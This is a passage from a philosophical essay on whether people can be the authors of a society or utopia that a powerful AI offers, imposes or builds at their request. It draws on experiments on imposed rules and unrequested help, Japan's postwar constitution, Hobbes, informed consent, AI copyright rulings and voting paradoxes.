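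However, the figure of 50 per cent includes many groups that voted the rule down and then played without it. Among the Chinese groups that had the rule, Vollan and colleagues report contributions of 59 per cent when people had chosen it and 60 per cent when it was imposed. So the Chinese participants treated chosen and imposed rules alike. The Swiss participants had contributed 64 per cent under a chosen rule and only 38 per cent under an imposed one, so the countries differed mainly in how people responded to an imposed rule.

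The researchers think this reflects attitudes to authority. Their evidence is better than a comparison of two countries, because they also asked each participant how far people should obey authorities. Among those who put less weight on obedience, supporters of the rule contributed 1.4 more of their 10 tokens when the group had chosen it, much as in the West. Among those who put more weight on obedience, there was no such increase. This fits Stilz's concession about people who don't much mind who governs them.

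Who imposes the rule may also matter. Vollan and colleagues cite an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (1999), who gave anagrams to children in San Francisco. Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose the topic and the marker colour themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when their mothers chose. The second group may not have felt that an outsider was imposing the choice, because their mothers were family. People who grow up with an AI might someday see it in a similar way, but it would be rash to assume so.

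In groups that voted the rule down, its supporters contributed 1.6 tokens fewer than when there had never been a rule. If an AI offered humanity a utopia and humanity declined, the people who had wanted it might similarly become less willing to cooperate with everyone else. The offer would then leave society worse off than if the AI had never made it, even though it respected everyone's right to refuse.

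### Paying to keep a decision

Voting experiments measure what people do after a decision has been made. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people want to make the decision themselves. That desire is hard to isolate because people usually also have a practical reason to keep control, which is that someone else might decide badly or selfishly.

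Their method has two stages. In the first, a participant could either keep control of a project or hand it to a partner. Whoever had control chose the project and how much costly effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. The participant stated the lowest effort from the partner at which they would hand over control. At that level, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive, and each option amounts to a gamble with known odds and prizes.

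In the second stage, the researchers offered each participant the same two gambles with nobody in charge of either, and measured how much guaranteed money each gamble was worth to them. The gamble from handing over the decision was worth about a sixth more on average, whereas the two should have been worth the same if people cared only about the money. People had therefore been treating £100 under their own control as equal to roughly £117 under someone else's. The large majority of participants put some extra value on deciding.

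Amodei's remark that people will often want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions therefore has some experimental support. But a premium of a sixth is modest. It would be far too small to make people refuse an AI that could make them twice as well off, although nobody knows whether it would stay the same when the decision was about a whole society rather than a few francs. People's willingness to pay for control also doesn't show that control is worth having, since many people prefer to pick their own lottery numbers even though this doesn't improve their chances.

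The participants were also deciding alone, whereas a citizen has only a tiny share in a collective decision. In a later experiment, teams that reached decisions smoothly placed much less value on keeping decisions for themselves than individuals did, and often none that the researchers could detect, while teams that quarrelled valued it very highly. If people value collective self-authorship mostly when they disagree with one another, that slightly weakens its appeal as an ideal.

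### Help from an AI that nobody asked for

None of these experiments involved a helper who might be better at the job. Harari and Amir (2025) come closer in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*. They asked full-time US workers to imagine preparing a client presentation. In the first study, 761 people read either that they had asked for help or that it had arrived unasked, from ChatGPT or from a colleague called Taylor. They then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence", and the researchers combined the ratings into a score for how threatened each person felt.

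People found help more threatening when they hadn't asked for it, whether it came from Taylor, the colleague, or from ChatGPT. The average threat score rose from 1.83 for requested help to 2.83 for unrequested help with Taylor, but only from 2.37 to 2.70 with ChatGPT. Unrequested help was therefore about equally threatening from both, but asking for help reduced the threat less when it came from ChatGPT. People who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept the help or use the helper again.

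The second study, with 571 people, compared offering help with providing it. In one version, an imaginary AI add-on for PowerPoint offered to help and asked whether to proceed. In another, it announced that it had already taken the liberty of drafting the presentation. The threat score was 2.93 for the offer and 2.84 for the finished draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The score was 2.47 when people had asked for help.

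This complicates the idea that an honest offer avoids the objection to an AI that acts unasked. But the feeling Harari and Amir measured is not the same as being wronged. A man of sixty may be hurt the first time a teenager offers him a seat on the bus, but the teenager would wrong him only by lifting him into it. An offer can imply that you need help and still leave the decision to you. An AI's offer of a utopia would imply that human politics as a whole needs help, and the AI would have good reason to think so. Harari and Amir cite Diebel and colleagues (2024), who found that unprompted AI support lowers people's sense of their own competence most when the AI appears very knowledgeable.

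The effects were small. In the first study, whether people had asked for the AI's help explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how threatened they felt. In the second, the differences between the three versions explained about 2 per cent. The participants also received no real help, so they had no chance to see an excellent draft and be glad of it. People might resent unrequested help only briefly if it were as valuable as a cure for their child's illness.

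### Japan's constitution

Mill predicted that liberty would not last among people who had received it from foreigners, and Japan is the standard counterexample. After Japan surrendered in August 1945, General Douglas MacArthur, commander of the American-led occupation, told the Japanese government to revise the 1889 constitution. A cabinet committee proposed modest changes that left sovereignty with the emperor. When a newspaper published a version of them in February 1946, MacArthur ordered his own staff to write a better draft. About two dozen Americans wrote it in roughly a week. Their draft made the people sovereign and the emperor a symbol, renounced war and guaranteed a long list of rights.

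The Japanese ministers had expected to discuss their own draft, and the American one shocked them. MacArthur's officers warned that he would put the American draft before the public himself if the cabinet would not sponsor it. They also suggested that the draft was the best way to protect the emperor, whom some of the Allies wanted to try as a war criminal. The cabinet gave in and published a revised version as its own work, and occupation censors kept the press from mentioning who had written it.

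Japanese voters and legislators had some say in the constitution, although its origins look like an imposition presented as an offer. Voters elected a new lower house in April 1946, in the first general election open to women, and parliament then spent months debating the text. It added a right to a minimum standard of wholesome and cultured living, which the Americans had not proposed. The lower house passed the constitution by 421 votes to 8, and it took effect in May 1947 without a referendum. The public seems to have liked much of it. In a newspaper poll in May 1946, about 85 per cent supported having the emperor as a symbol and 70 per cent supported renouncing war, although the respondents were better educated than average and had not been officially told whose ideas they were approving.

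Japanese conservatives have long called Japan's postwar constitution the "imposed constitution", and the Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed for most of the time since 1955, was founded partly to replace it. Others reject the label, including the legal scholar David Law in his essay "The Myth of the Imposed Constitution". The historian Koseki Shōichi has stressed how much Japanese people contributed. A private group of Japanese scholars published a draft in December 1945 that made the people sovereign, and MacArthur's staff studied it before writing their own. Japanese officials also persuaded the Americans to add a second chamber of parliament. On this view, the occupation overruled a conservative cabinet more than the Japanese public, many of whom wanted the changes the cabinet was refusing.

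Japanese women had perhaps the most to gain. Some had campaigned for the vote for decades, but the old parliament granted it only in December 1945, under the occupation. Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old on MacArthur's staff who had grown up in Tokyo, drafted the clause on equality in marriage. In Walzer's view, foreigners should have waited until a women's movement was strong enough to transform the country by itself. It is hard to say how long that would have taken, and hard to tell Japanese women that the clause is worth less because of who wrote it.

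As of 2026, Japan has never amended its constitution. This is limited evidence of approval, because an amendment needs two-thirds of each house and then a majority in a referendum, and parliament has never put one to the voters. Governments have instead reinterpreted the clause that renounces war, and Japan now has substantial armed forces under a text that appears to forbid them. Better evidence comes from early 1947, when MacArthur told Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru that the Japanese would be free to review the constitution after it had been in force for a year. Yoshida's government did not use that opportunity, but Japan was still under occupation, and the government may have doubted how free it really was.

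## Does asking for something make you its author?

In 1946 Japan's lower house voted almost unanimously for a constitution that began as an American draft. The legislators had permitted it, and voters could reasonably praise or blame them for passing it, but much of it was not their idea. They might seem more like its authors if they had asked the Americans for a constitution. Whether asking makes that difference is easier to judge for one person than for a country, because one person can ask without holding a vote.

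### Hobbes's authors and actors

Thomas Hobbes thought that giving someone authority was enough to make you an author. He explained why in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, his 1651 defence of absolute government. Skinner (2007), in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives*, calls the chapter Hobbes's most extended analysis of the idea and finds no counterpart to it in the earlier versions of his political theory.

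Hobbes borrows his terms from the theatre. Anyone who speaks or acts for someone else, such as a lawyer or a deputy, is an "actor". The "author" owns the actor's words and deeds, much as a landlord owns a house. If the author authorizes the actor to make a contract, the author has to keep it as if he had made it himself.

This holds only for what the person was given permission to do, "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further". A farmer who sends his brother to market to buy a cow has to pay for the cow, but not for the racehorse the brother also agreed to buy. The horse's seller should have checked what the brother had permission to buy. If the brother only pretended to have permission, Hobbes counts him as the author, and he has to pay. By the same rule, an AI that built a utopia unasked and claimed to act in humanity's name would be the utopia's only author. But people who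 give a representative unlimited authority, or authority "without stint", own everything the representative does.

Hobbes's use of "author" is a little misleading. A playwright writes the lines that actors speak, but Hobbes's author is someone who authorizes an actor and must then answer for what the actor does, even if the author had no part in deciding it. This is a reasonable account of who is responsible for a deed, but not of whose judgement shaped it.

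Later in *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that subjects cannot accuse their ruler of wronging them, because they are the authors of whatever the ruler does and would be accusing themselves. If he is right, an unlimited request is a bad bargain, because the person who makes it loses the right to complain about the result without gaining any say in it.

### What a patient authorizes

Doctors and lawyers have needed a more careful account of authorization. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) define informed consent as an autonomous authorization. A patient gives it if she substantially understands what she is doing, is substantially free from other people's control, acts intentionally, and authorizes a professional to go ahead. The last condition distinguishes consenting from giving in. A man who has an operation because he thinks one must obey doctors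 has submitted to it without authorizing it.

On this account, a patient who authorizes an operation takes responsibility for it and passes her authority to perform it to the surgeon. Depending on the circumstances, she either shares responsibility for the consequences with the surgeon or bears all of it, provided that the surgeon isn't negligent. This is a weaker kind of authorization than Hobbes had in mind, since the surgeon doesn't act in the patient's name.

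Faden and Beauchamp call the source of a proposal "a matter of indifference." A woman who reads about an operation and asks for it authorizes it no more fully than a woman who agrees to it when her surgeon suggests it. If that also holds for societies, a utopia that humanity requested would be no better authorized than one that the AI proposed and humanity accepted with equal understanding. Any advantage of asking would have to come from something other than authorization.

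They also allow authorization to be broad or narrow. A patient can authorize one specific procedure or, less commonly, authorize a doctor to make all the decisions about her treatment. An open request could therefore be genuine consent. But they were discouraged by a survey that asked Americans what "informed consent" meant. One of the most common answers was letting the doctor do whatever he thought necessary or best, and 21 per cent said they had no idea. Some people who leave everything to an expert may therefore not realise that they had a choice.

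### "You asked for it"

When people say "you asked for it", they may mean that you permitted it, are responsible for it, own it or deserve the credit for it. Asking for something does much more to establish some of these than others.

Suppose a woman asks a surgeon for a new hip. She has permitted the operation, so he doesn't wrong her by cutting her open. She is also answerable for her choice. If her recovery takes six months, as he warned her it might, she can't blame him for it, and her sister may fairly ask why she scheduled the operation for the month before the wedding. The new hip is hers, but it would be hers even if she hadn't asked for it, just as a man who gets one while unconscious after a car crash owns his. The surgeon performed the operation, so the credit for the technique belongs to him.

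Permission and responsibility usually go together, but a person can be responsible for something they had no right to permit. If a man asks a barber to shave his sleeping brother's head, his request doesn't give the barber permission, because the head is his brother's. He is still responsible, and his brother would be right to be angry with both of them. Anyone who asked an AI to remake society would be partly in this position, since they would be asking for changes to other people's lives as well as their own. Their request could make them responsible for the resulting utopia without making it permissible.

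A vague request makes people responsible for more choices they never considered. A woman who tells a decorator to do whatever he likes with her living room can't complain that he painted it yellow, though she can if he removes the ceiling, because ordinary requests have limits that nobody bothers to state. Within those limits, the less she specifies, the more she has to answer for and the less of the design is hers. An open request would likewise increase humanity's responsibility for the result while reducing its part in shaping it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that such a request would make humanity the author.

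Asking does even less to establish ownership. A boy who asks for a bicycle and gets it for Christmas owns it because his parents gave it to him, and his sister owns her surprise bicycle for the same reason. For a society, the nearest thing to ownership is the right to keep its institutions or change them, and an AI could grant or withhold that right whether or not anyone had asked it to build anything. The overnight constitution belonged to the people in this sense by the first morning, because they could amend it. A people that asked an AI to arrange the world as it saw fit might never get that right.

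Credit is more complicated, because asking can be an achievement. In 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. He deserves some credit for the landing because he chose a goal that many people thought foolish or too expensive and staked his reputation on it, though the engineers deserve the credit for working out how to do it. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of Carol, a nineteen-year-old who talks to doctors and friends and then agrees to give a kidney to her injured twin sister. She deserves a great deal of credit for her generosity, but not for performing the transplant.

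Kennedy and Carol earned their credit by doing something difficult. Asking a trustworthy AI to make everything good would not be difficult, so it is unclear why anyone would deserve credit for it. The people who made the AI trustworthy would deserve plenty of credit for the AI, but not for the society it designed, much as a violinist's teacher gets some credit for the violinist's skill but little for the concert.

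### Receiving, accepting and asking

People can also benefit from something they never requested, and philosophers disagree about when this obligates them. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines that your neighbours find a public address system, use it to entertain the neighbourhood, and assign each adult, including you, a day to run it. Other people play records, read the news and tell funny stories, and you sometimes open your window to listen. After 138 days, your turn comes. Nozick thinks you need not give up your day, especially if you would rather have had neither the entertainment nor the duty. He compares the scheme to throwing books into people's houses and then demanding money for them. He thinks a benefactor has even less claim to payment if the benefit cost nothing to provide, which might be nearly true of a superintelligent AI.

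In *The Principle of Fair Play*, Simmons (1979) replies that Nozick's examples involve benefits that people merely receive. Simmons defends a limited version of the principle that those who benefit from other people's cooperation should do their share. He thinks it applies only to people who accept the benefits, either by trying to get them and succeeding or by taking them willingly and knowingly.

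Simmons gives the example of Jones, whose neighbours vote to dig a public well. Jones opposes it, says that nothing could make him consent and pays nothing. Once the well is finished, he sneaks out every night to fetch water. Simmons thinks Jones now owes his share of the cost, although he never consented. So accepting a benefit can put someone under an obligation without amounting to consent.

Unlike a well, many benefits are what Simmons calls "open", meaning people can't avoid them without considerable inconvenience. Most of what governments provide is like this. Someone who doesn't want the rule of law or military protection has to emigrate. People can accept open benefits, but only if they understand who is providing them and don't think the benefits are forced on them or outweighed by the burdens. Simmons doubts that most citizens meet these conditions.

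An imposed utopia would consist largely of open benefits, which people receive without seeking them, and if it covered the world there would be nowhere to emigrate to. Breathing its clean air and using its honest courts therefore wouldn't show that people had accepted it. Even someone who went out of their way to enjoy it might not owe anything. When Jones takes water from a well that his neighbours paid for and maintain, he takes advantage of them. If an AI had dug the well without anyone having to give anything up, he would not be cheating anyone by filling a bucket. People might still owe one another something for obeying the new laws, but they would owe it for each other's cooperation, not for the AI's work.

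Accepting the water doesn't make Jones the author of the well, and wouldn't even if he fetched it openly and paid his share. Someone who requests a well also takes the initiative and can say what sort of well they want.

Ichikawa (2020), in *Presupposition and Consent*, offers some linguistic evidence that initiative matters. On this view, saying that someone "consented" to an act presupposes that someone else requested it. It would be odd to say either that a diner consented to the soup she ordered or that she didn't. This is a point about the word "consent", and her order still permits the waiter to bring the soup. But it may explain why people proud of having asked for something dislike hearing that they consented to it.

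Initiative also affects responsibility. A man who asks for a tattoo of his girlfriend's name and later regrets it has less of an excuse than one whose tattooist suggested it. But taking the initiative doesn't seem to make someone an author. Pope Julius II took the initiative over the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, and he originally planned for it to show the twelve apostles. Michelangelo later wrote that he had told the pope this would turn out a poor thing, and that the pope then let him do as he liked. Historians doubt that he had quite that much freedom, but the more freedom we think he had, the less the ceiling seems like the pope's work.

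Deciding the content can give people a much stronger claim to authorship than making the request. If an architect asks a couple what sort of house they want and the couple reply with forty pages of drawings, they have a good claim to be its authors, even though the architect spoke first. An AI could likewise begin the conversation and still let people decide most of what it built. With an open request, people begin the conversation but the AI makes the decisions.

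### How much does a request settle?

To illustrate the difference, suppose a society has twenty features that matter, each with only two possible settings. For example, people either have to work or they don't, and parents either may or may not choose their children's schools. There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible societies. Each feature the request specifies halves the number of societies that would satisfy the request.

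| Features the request fixes | Features the AI settles | Societies that would satisfy the request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 19 | 524,288 |
| 5 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 5 | 32 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 |

If a society is defined by twenty yes-or-no features and a request fixes five of them, the AI decides the other fifteen, choosing one society from the 32,768 that remain. Counting decisions seems a fairer way to judge authorship than counting the societies ruled out. The request rules out almost 97 per cent of the possible societies, but the first few decisions eliminate most of the possibilities whoever makes them.

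An open request, such as asking an AI to make things good, settles almost nothing because it fixes none of the twenty features. It does rule out the bad societies, which leaves perhaps a thousand of the million. But the AI decides which thousand are good and which one to build. If the person asking thinks a good society needs hard work and the AI thinks it needs leisure, the request doesn't determine which of them is right.

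The main weakness of this count is that features differ in importance. Whether people can remove their rulers matters more than whether shops open on Sundays. Someone who settled the five most important features would have a better claim to authorship than someone who settled fifteen trivial ones. We could weight the features, but people would disagree about the weights, and whoever chose them would be doing part of the designing. The features also depend on one another. A request that nobody should have to work and everyone should have a comfortable income already settles a good deal about taxes.

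If the AI wrote the list of questions, people could answer all twenty and still be choosing only among societies the AI had thought to ask about. Their request would be detailed by the table's count, but a question missing from the list might have mattered more to them than any on it.

### Asking a machine for a picture or a story

American courts have had to decide how much a person must specify when requesting a work to count as its author. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled on a dispute between a charity for homeless people and a sculptor it had commissioned to depict a homeless family. The charity had the idea, but the sculptor counted as an author because he had designed and made the figures. An appeals court had already found that the charity did not become a joint author merely by commissioning the sculpture and giving detailed suggestions. In 1991 another appeals court ruled that a man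 was the author of a set of maps, although a printer had prepared the copies, because his instructions had left the printer nothing of substance to decide.

The same reasoning now applies to requests to AI. The U.S. Copyright Office announced in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that copyright can protect an AI's output only where a human has determined enough of its expressive elements, and that merely providing prompts is not enough. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office's reason: "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control". The Office limited this to current technology, so it didn't rule out that a request to a more controllable AI could make someone an author.

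The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes one of the US Copyright Office's examples, a request for a picture of a cat in a robe. The request left the cat's breed, colouring, size and pose to the AI. The Office was more generous to the artist Kris Kashtanova, who had given an AI a drawing as well as a written prompt. Copyright could protect the parts of the drawing still recognisable in the result.

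An AI can't be the author under American law either. The inventor Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said his machine had made by itself, and the courts ruled against him. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026). So a picture that someone requests in a few words may legally have no author.

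Copyright is a harsh test of who authored a society, because by design it doesn't protect ideas. The charity's idea for a sculpture didn't make it a co-author. But if people decided that nobody should inherit a fortune and left the AI to draft the law, they would have made the most important decision about that law.

*Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) examines whether people feel that a work they requested is theirs. Its 31 participants produced stories of 150 to 200 words, either by writing them or by giving an AI a prompt of a set length. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much each story felt like their own.

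| What the participant wrote | Average feeling of ownership |
|---|---|
| A prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 |
| The story itself | 6.29 |

People felt more ownership of a story when they specified more in the prompt, but even when the prompt was as long as the story, they felt much less ownership than they did of a story they had written themselves. When Joshi and Vogel required still longer prompts in a second experiment, ownership levelled off. Ownership was also more closely related to how similar the story was to the prompt than to how long the participant had spent writing, which suggests that content mattered more than time.

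These were small experiments on a trivial task, and feeling like an author doesn't make someone an author. What people declare about authorship can also differ from what they feel. Joshi and Vogel cite a study by Draxler and colleagues in which people who signed AI-written postcards didn't feel that the text was theirs, but didn't name the AI as an author. They also cite a study by Lehmann and colleagues in which people felt more ownership of a text when they accepted the AI's suggestions by hand than when the software inserted them automatically. If an AI asked people to approve a constitution clause by clause, they might therefore feel more like the constitution's authors, even if they changed nothing.

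## Can a vote make a whole people the authors?

The couple who gave their architect forty pages of drawings had a good claim to have authored their house. Suppose humanity makes an equally detailed request for a society. Five billion adults vote on it, 60 per cent support it, and the AI builds exactly what it describes. A woman in the majority read the plan, liked it and ticked a box. A man in the minority voted against it because he thought it was a terrible mistake. It isn't obvious that either of them is an author of the society they now share.

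Philosophers have tried to connect collective decisions to individual members in four ways. A voter might be an author because their vote helped cause the result, because they identify with the decision, or because they acted jointly with other voters. Or the group itself might be the author, whether or not its members are.

### One vote among five billion

Someone who decides alone controls the result, because a different choice would have produced a different result. A voter has that kind of control only when everyone else's votes are exactly tied. Suppose there are n other voters, each as likely to vote yes as no. The chance of a tie is the number of ways exactly half of them could vote yes, divided by 2^n, the number of ways they could all vote. For large n, this is about √(2/(πn)).

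| Other voters | Chance of a tie if each is 50 per cent likely to vote yes | Chance of a tie if each is 51 per cent likely to vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 13 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 930 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,250 | about 1 in 10^90 |
| 5 billion | 1 in 89,000 | about 1 in 10^434,000 |

The 1 in 89,000 chance of a tie depends on perfectly even odds. At 51 per cent support, the chance is effectively zero. Nobody knows the level of support beforehand. If it were equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, the chance of a tie among five billion people would be about one in a billion.

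Lovett and Zuehl (2022) reply in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy* that a person can help cause an outcome that would have happened without them. If ten people push a car that eight could have moved, all ten help move it. Likewise, everyone who votes for the winning side contributes to its victory, even if it wins by a hundred million votes.

This seems right about causes, but someone can help cause a thing without being its author. The merchant who sold Michelangelo his plaster helped cause the Sistine ceiling in this way. The man who voted no didn't help cause the result at all, since he tried to prevent it. The vote was fair to him because he had the same chance as everyone else to influence the result, but that doesn't make him its author.

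### Accepting a decision you voted against

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim published a puzzle about people like this man in 1962. He described democracy as a machine that takes in citizens' choices and produces a decision. *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox*, a 1993 article, quotes his question about a citizen who wanted policy A when the machine chose policy B: "How can the citizen accept the machine's choice"? Accepting it seems to mean thinking that B ought to be enacted, yet the citizen still thinks A ought to be.

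González-Ricoy (2017) sets out the puzzle in four steps in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*. In the case of the AI vote, the man believes that the AI should not build the society. As a democrat, he also believes that the majority's choice should be carried out. The majority has voted to have it built. So he must also believe that the AI should build it, which seems to contradict his first belief.

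He could escape by giving up his original view and saying that he only ever wanted what most people wanted. González-Ricoy compares this to a woman, Mary, who distrusts her own taste and votes for whatever dish she expects her friends to choose. That works if her friends know what they like, but if they are all like Mary, none of them can decide how to vote. This answer also misdescribes the many people who vote for a cause they know will lose and still believe in it afterwards.

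Or he could give up his commitment to the majority and obey only to stay out of trouble. But then he would impose his own policy if he had the power, so he would hardly be a democrat.

González-Ricoy's own solution is that one of the man's beliefs is about which policy is just, and the other is about which procedure has the right to settle the matter. Similarly, a tennis player can believe both that her ball was in and that the umpire's call should stand. González-Ricoy argues that the procedure deserves respect even when it goes wrong, because people reasonably disagree about what is just, overruling them would be paternalistic, and they have a right to make some wrong decisions democratically.

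This explains how the man can accept the result without contradicting himself. But he may have excellent reasons to live peacefully in a society he had no part in authoring, just as the tennis player can accept a call without being the umpire. González-Ricoy also assumes that people on the losing side can still organise, demonstrate and petition for a change. His argument might not apply if the society they voted on removed those opportunities.

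### Seeing the decision as your own

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that people on the losing side of a vote still obey only themselves. He thought a citizen voting on a law should ask whether it matches the general will, not whether it suits him personally. The general will is roughly what the citizens want as members of a community with a common good. In Rousseau's view, a citizen who is outvoted was mistaken about the general will, and a win for his side would have gone against his own real will.

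Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that Rousseau's general will is both the result of a majority vote under certain conditions and the decision each person would reach after due reflection. The two can differ. Rousseau himself thought that factions could corrupt a vote, and that losing showed you were mistaken only while the majority still expressed the general will. Losing a vote is also a weaker reason to change your mind about whether people should have to work than it is to check your arithmetic.

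Rousseau's view could also make the vote unnecessary. If the general will is a fact about what people would want after reflection, a superintelligent AI could probably discover it more reliably than an election could. It might then tell the people what they had willed. Revel and Pénigaud discuss Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", in which a computer called Multivac briefly interviews one voter and then decides who should run the country. They argue that there is no collective will to discover, because what people want depends partly on how they are asked and how their answers are combined. They would let AI help people understand one another's views, but would not make its summaries binding.

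Stilz's account of citizens as makers relies on their willing affirmation and doesn't need a general will. In a later book, which Lovett and Zuehl quote, she argues that state coercion threatens people's autonomy, but that they can still experience autonomy if the coercion reflects their own judgements about how they should be governed and by whom. This can include someone who voted against the plan but still affirms the practice of deciding such things by vote.

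However, people can identify with things they did nothing to bring about. A football fan who watched the match from her sofa will say "we won". People who grew up in a utopia an AI had imposed on their grandparents might affirm it sincerely, without having been manipulated. Stilz could accept that their government was then legitimate. But if affirming a utopia were enough to make people its authors, a population could become the author of something it never decided on. Lovett and Zuehl avoid this by requiring an actual causal connection, arguing that liking your life is different from having shaped it.

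*A Public Conception of Political Authority* also argues that approval isn't enough, because an authority can be tyrannical even if people consent to it, its laws are reasonable and its procedures are fair and egalitarian. On its account, a legitimate authority has to act "in our name" rather than "for us", so that its rules are our rules and we are responsible for them. An AI that won a fair vote might still only be acting "for us".

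### Acting together

Lovett and Zuehl think that voters can be joint authors. They start with two people who decide together to paint their house blue. Each aims for them to paint it together and plans to do a part that fits with the other's. One might do the front and back while the other does the sides. Each would also do their part only if they thought the other would. People with these attitudes have a joint intention. If it brings about the result in the normal way, they are its joint authors, even if none of them controlled it alone.

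A common worry is that someone with one five-billionth of the votes can have only one five-billionth of the authorship. Lovett and Zuehl reply that we should look at how much the joint intention influenced the result, and that an intention becomes more powerful when more people share it. A choir of two hundred gives a joint performance just as much as a choir of twenty does. Lovett and Zuehl do require each member to have some influence, however small, so someone who stays home on election day doesn't share in the authorship.

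It is harder to know whether voters share an intention than whether a choir does, because choirs rehearse. Lovett and Zuehl ask us to imagine that many Democrats voted for Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 with the joint aim of creating Social Security, the American system of public pensions. Those voters would then be among its authors. It is less clear that the real voters of 1932 shared such an aim. The Democratic platform called for old-age insurance run by the individual states and a cut of a quarter in federal spending, and many people probably just wanted to be rid of President Hoover.

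A worldwide vote for a utopia would have the same difficulty. One voter wants a cure for her son's illness, another wants never to work again, and a third wants cleaner rivers. They may all vote for a plan that includes all three, but they may share only the intention that the AI should make things better. On Lovett and Zuehl's account, they would jointly author only that much. A request can therefore be very detailed while the joint intention behind it is almost as vague as an open request.

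Lovett and Zuehl accept that people on the losing side get less authorship, but give two reasons why they still get some. The first is that parties take turns in power and usually change existing policy only a little, so today's losers shaped many of the laws they live under. The second is that people who disagree about the details of a policy often agree about its general character. British voters may argue over whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service but still share the intention that it should exist.

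The point about taking turns is little comfort to the man who voted no if humanity votes once and the AI then builds something lasting. The point about general character is more helpful to him. He may share the majority's aim that nobody should go hungry, and he may have wanted the matter to go to a vote. But Lovett and Zuehl admit that authoring a procedure falls far short of authoring its outcome. They also think smaller communities can usually achieve more joint authorship because they contain less disagreement, which would make humanity as a whole the hardest group in which to achieve it.

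Joint authors also need reasonable alternatives. Lovett and Zuehl argue that the labourers who built the pyramids did not author them, partly because anyone who tried to organise the workers to build something else would have been executed. They also think that someone who must become an engineer or be shot has little authorship over becoming one. The lab employee whom Teslo met thought the realistic alternative to rule by a benevolent AI was everyone dying. If voters believed that too, even a unanimous vote would give them little authorship.

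### What did humanity ask for?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that a group can be an author in its own right. A company or a state can hold views, act on them and answer for them as one body. It can owe money that none of its members owes. If humanity were organised in this way, it could be the author of a request even if no individual was.

But a group has to hold consistent views to act on them, and majority voting doesn't guarantee this. Suppose humanity is split into three equal blocs, and everyone agrees that the AI should proceed if it is safe and its plan is good, but not otherwise.

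| | Is the AI safe? | Is the plan good? | Should it proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each bloc's views are consistent, yet two-thirds of humanity think the AI is safe, two-thirds think the plan is good, and two-thirds oppose proceeding. If people vote on safety and quality and officials draw the conclusion, humanity has asked for the utopia, but if people vote only on whether to proceed, humanity has turned it down. Both procedures count everyone equally, so whoever writes the ballot may settle the result.

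Suppose the AI should proceed only if it is safe, its plan is good and the plan is fair to everyone. Humanity is split into three equal blocs. Bloc A doubts only the AI's safety, Bloc B only the plan's quality and Bloc C only its fairness. Each condition has a two-thirds majority, so the AI would go ahead if people voted on the conditions separately, even though every person on Earth is against it.

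The trouble can also arise with a single question. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with seven voters and three candidates, who could also be three plans for a utopia. Four voters rank plan A first, B second and C last. Two rank B first, then C, then A, and one ranks C first, then B, then A. Plan A wins if we count only first choices, but plan B wins by 9 points to 8 if each plan gets two points for a first place and one for a second.

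List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure meeting a few modest conditions can always turn consistent individual views into consistent group views. To act as one agent, a group must sometimes depart from those conditions, for example by accepting conclusions that most of its members reject. This is a good reason to think that the group's views are its own, but it is also why the group's being an author doesn't make its members authors. Lovett and Zuehl find it mysterious how a group agent could make its members more autonomous when its will is separate from theirs. If a company wins a prize for a car that every employee had argued against, the prize may belong to the company, but no employee can say the car was what they wanted.

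Nida-Rümelin's *Zur Philosophie der Demokratie* discusses such paradoxes as an argument against seeing democracy as a collective actor that stands for everyone's combined interests. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that each citizen should ideally be able to authorize the use of state power by accepting the procedures that govern it, without approving every detail. If people had agreed beforehand on how to word the ballot, they would have some reason to accept a result they disliked. But they would have authorized only the procedure, and might still not recognise the outcome as theirs.

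An AI could also consult people without their forming a group. Revel and Pénigaud observe that members of a citizens' assembly, who may meet over several months, come to see themselves as a group and claim authorship of its proposals. People who each talk privately to an AI form no such group, even if it summarises all their views accurately. An AI could therefore interview five billion people and write up humanity's request without any collective agent having made that request.

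### Was anyone ever the author?

Some philosophers think that citizens don't author their laws in any sense worth having. Estlund describes democracy as a system in which everyone is equally subject to the law, and so mostly to the combined wills of other people. Rousseau asked how political rule could exist without anyone being subject to others. Estlund thinks we should instead ask what might justify such subjection, and whether democracy helps to justify it.

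Niko Kolodny likewise explains the value of democracy without appealing to authorship. He thinks it prevents some people from ranking above others. *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence* (Bistagnino, 2025) describes Kolodny's argument that representative democracy can do this if citizens keep enough control over decisions. On this view, it is valuable that the woman who voted yes has as much say as anyone else, but she could never have been the author of a decision made by five billion people.

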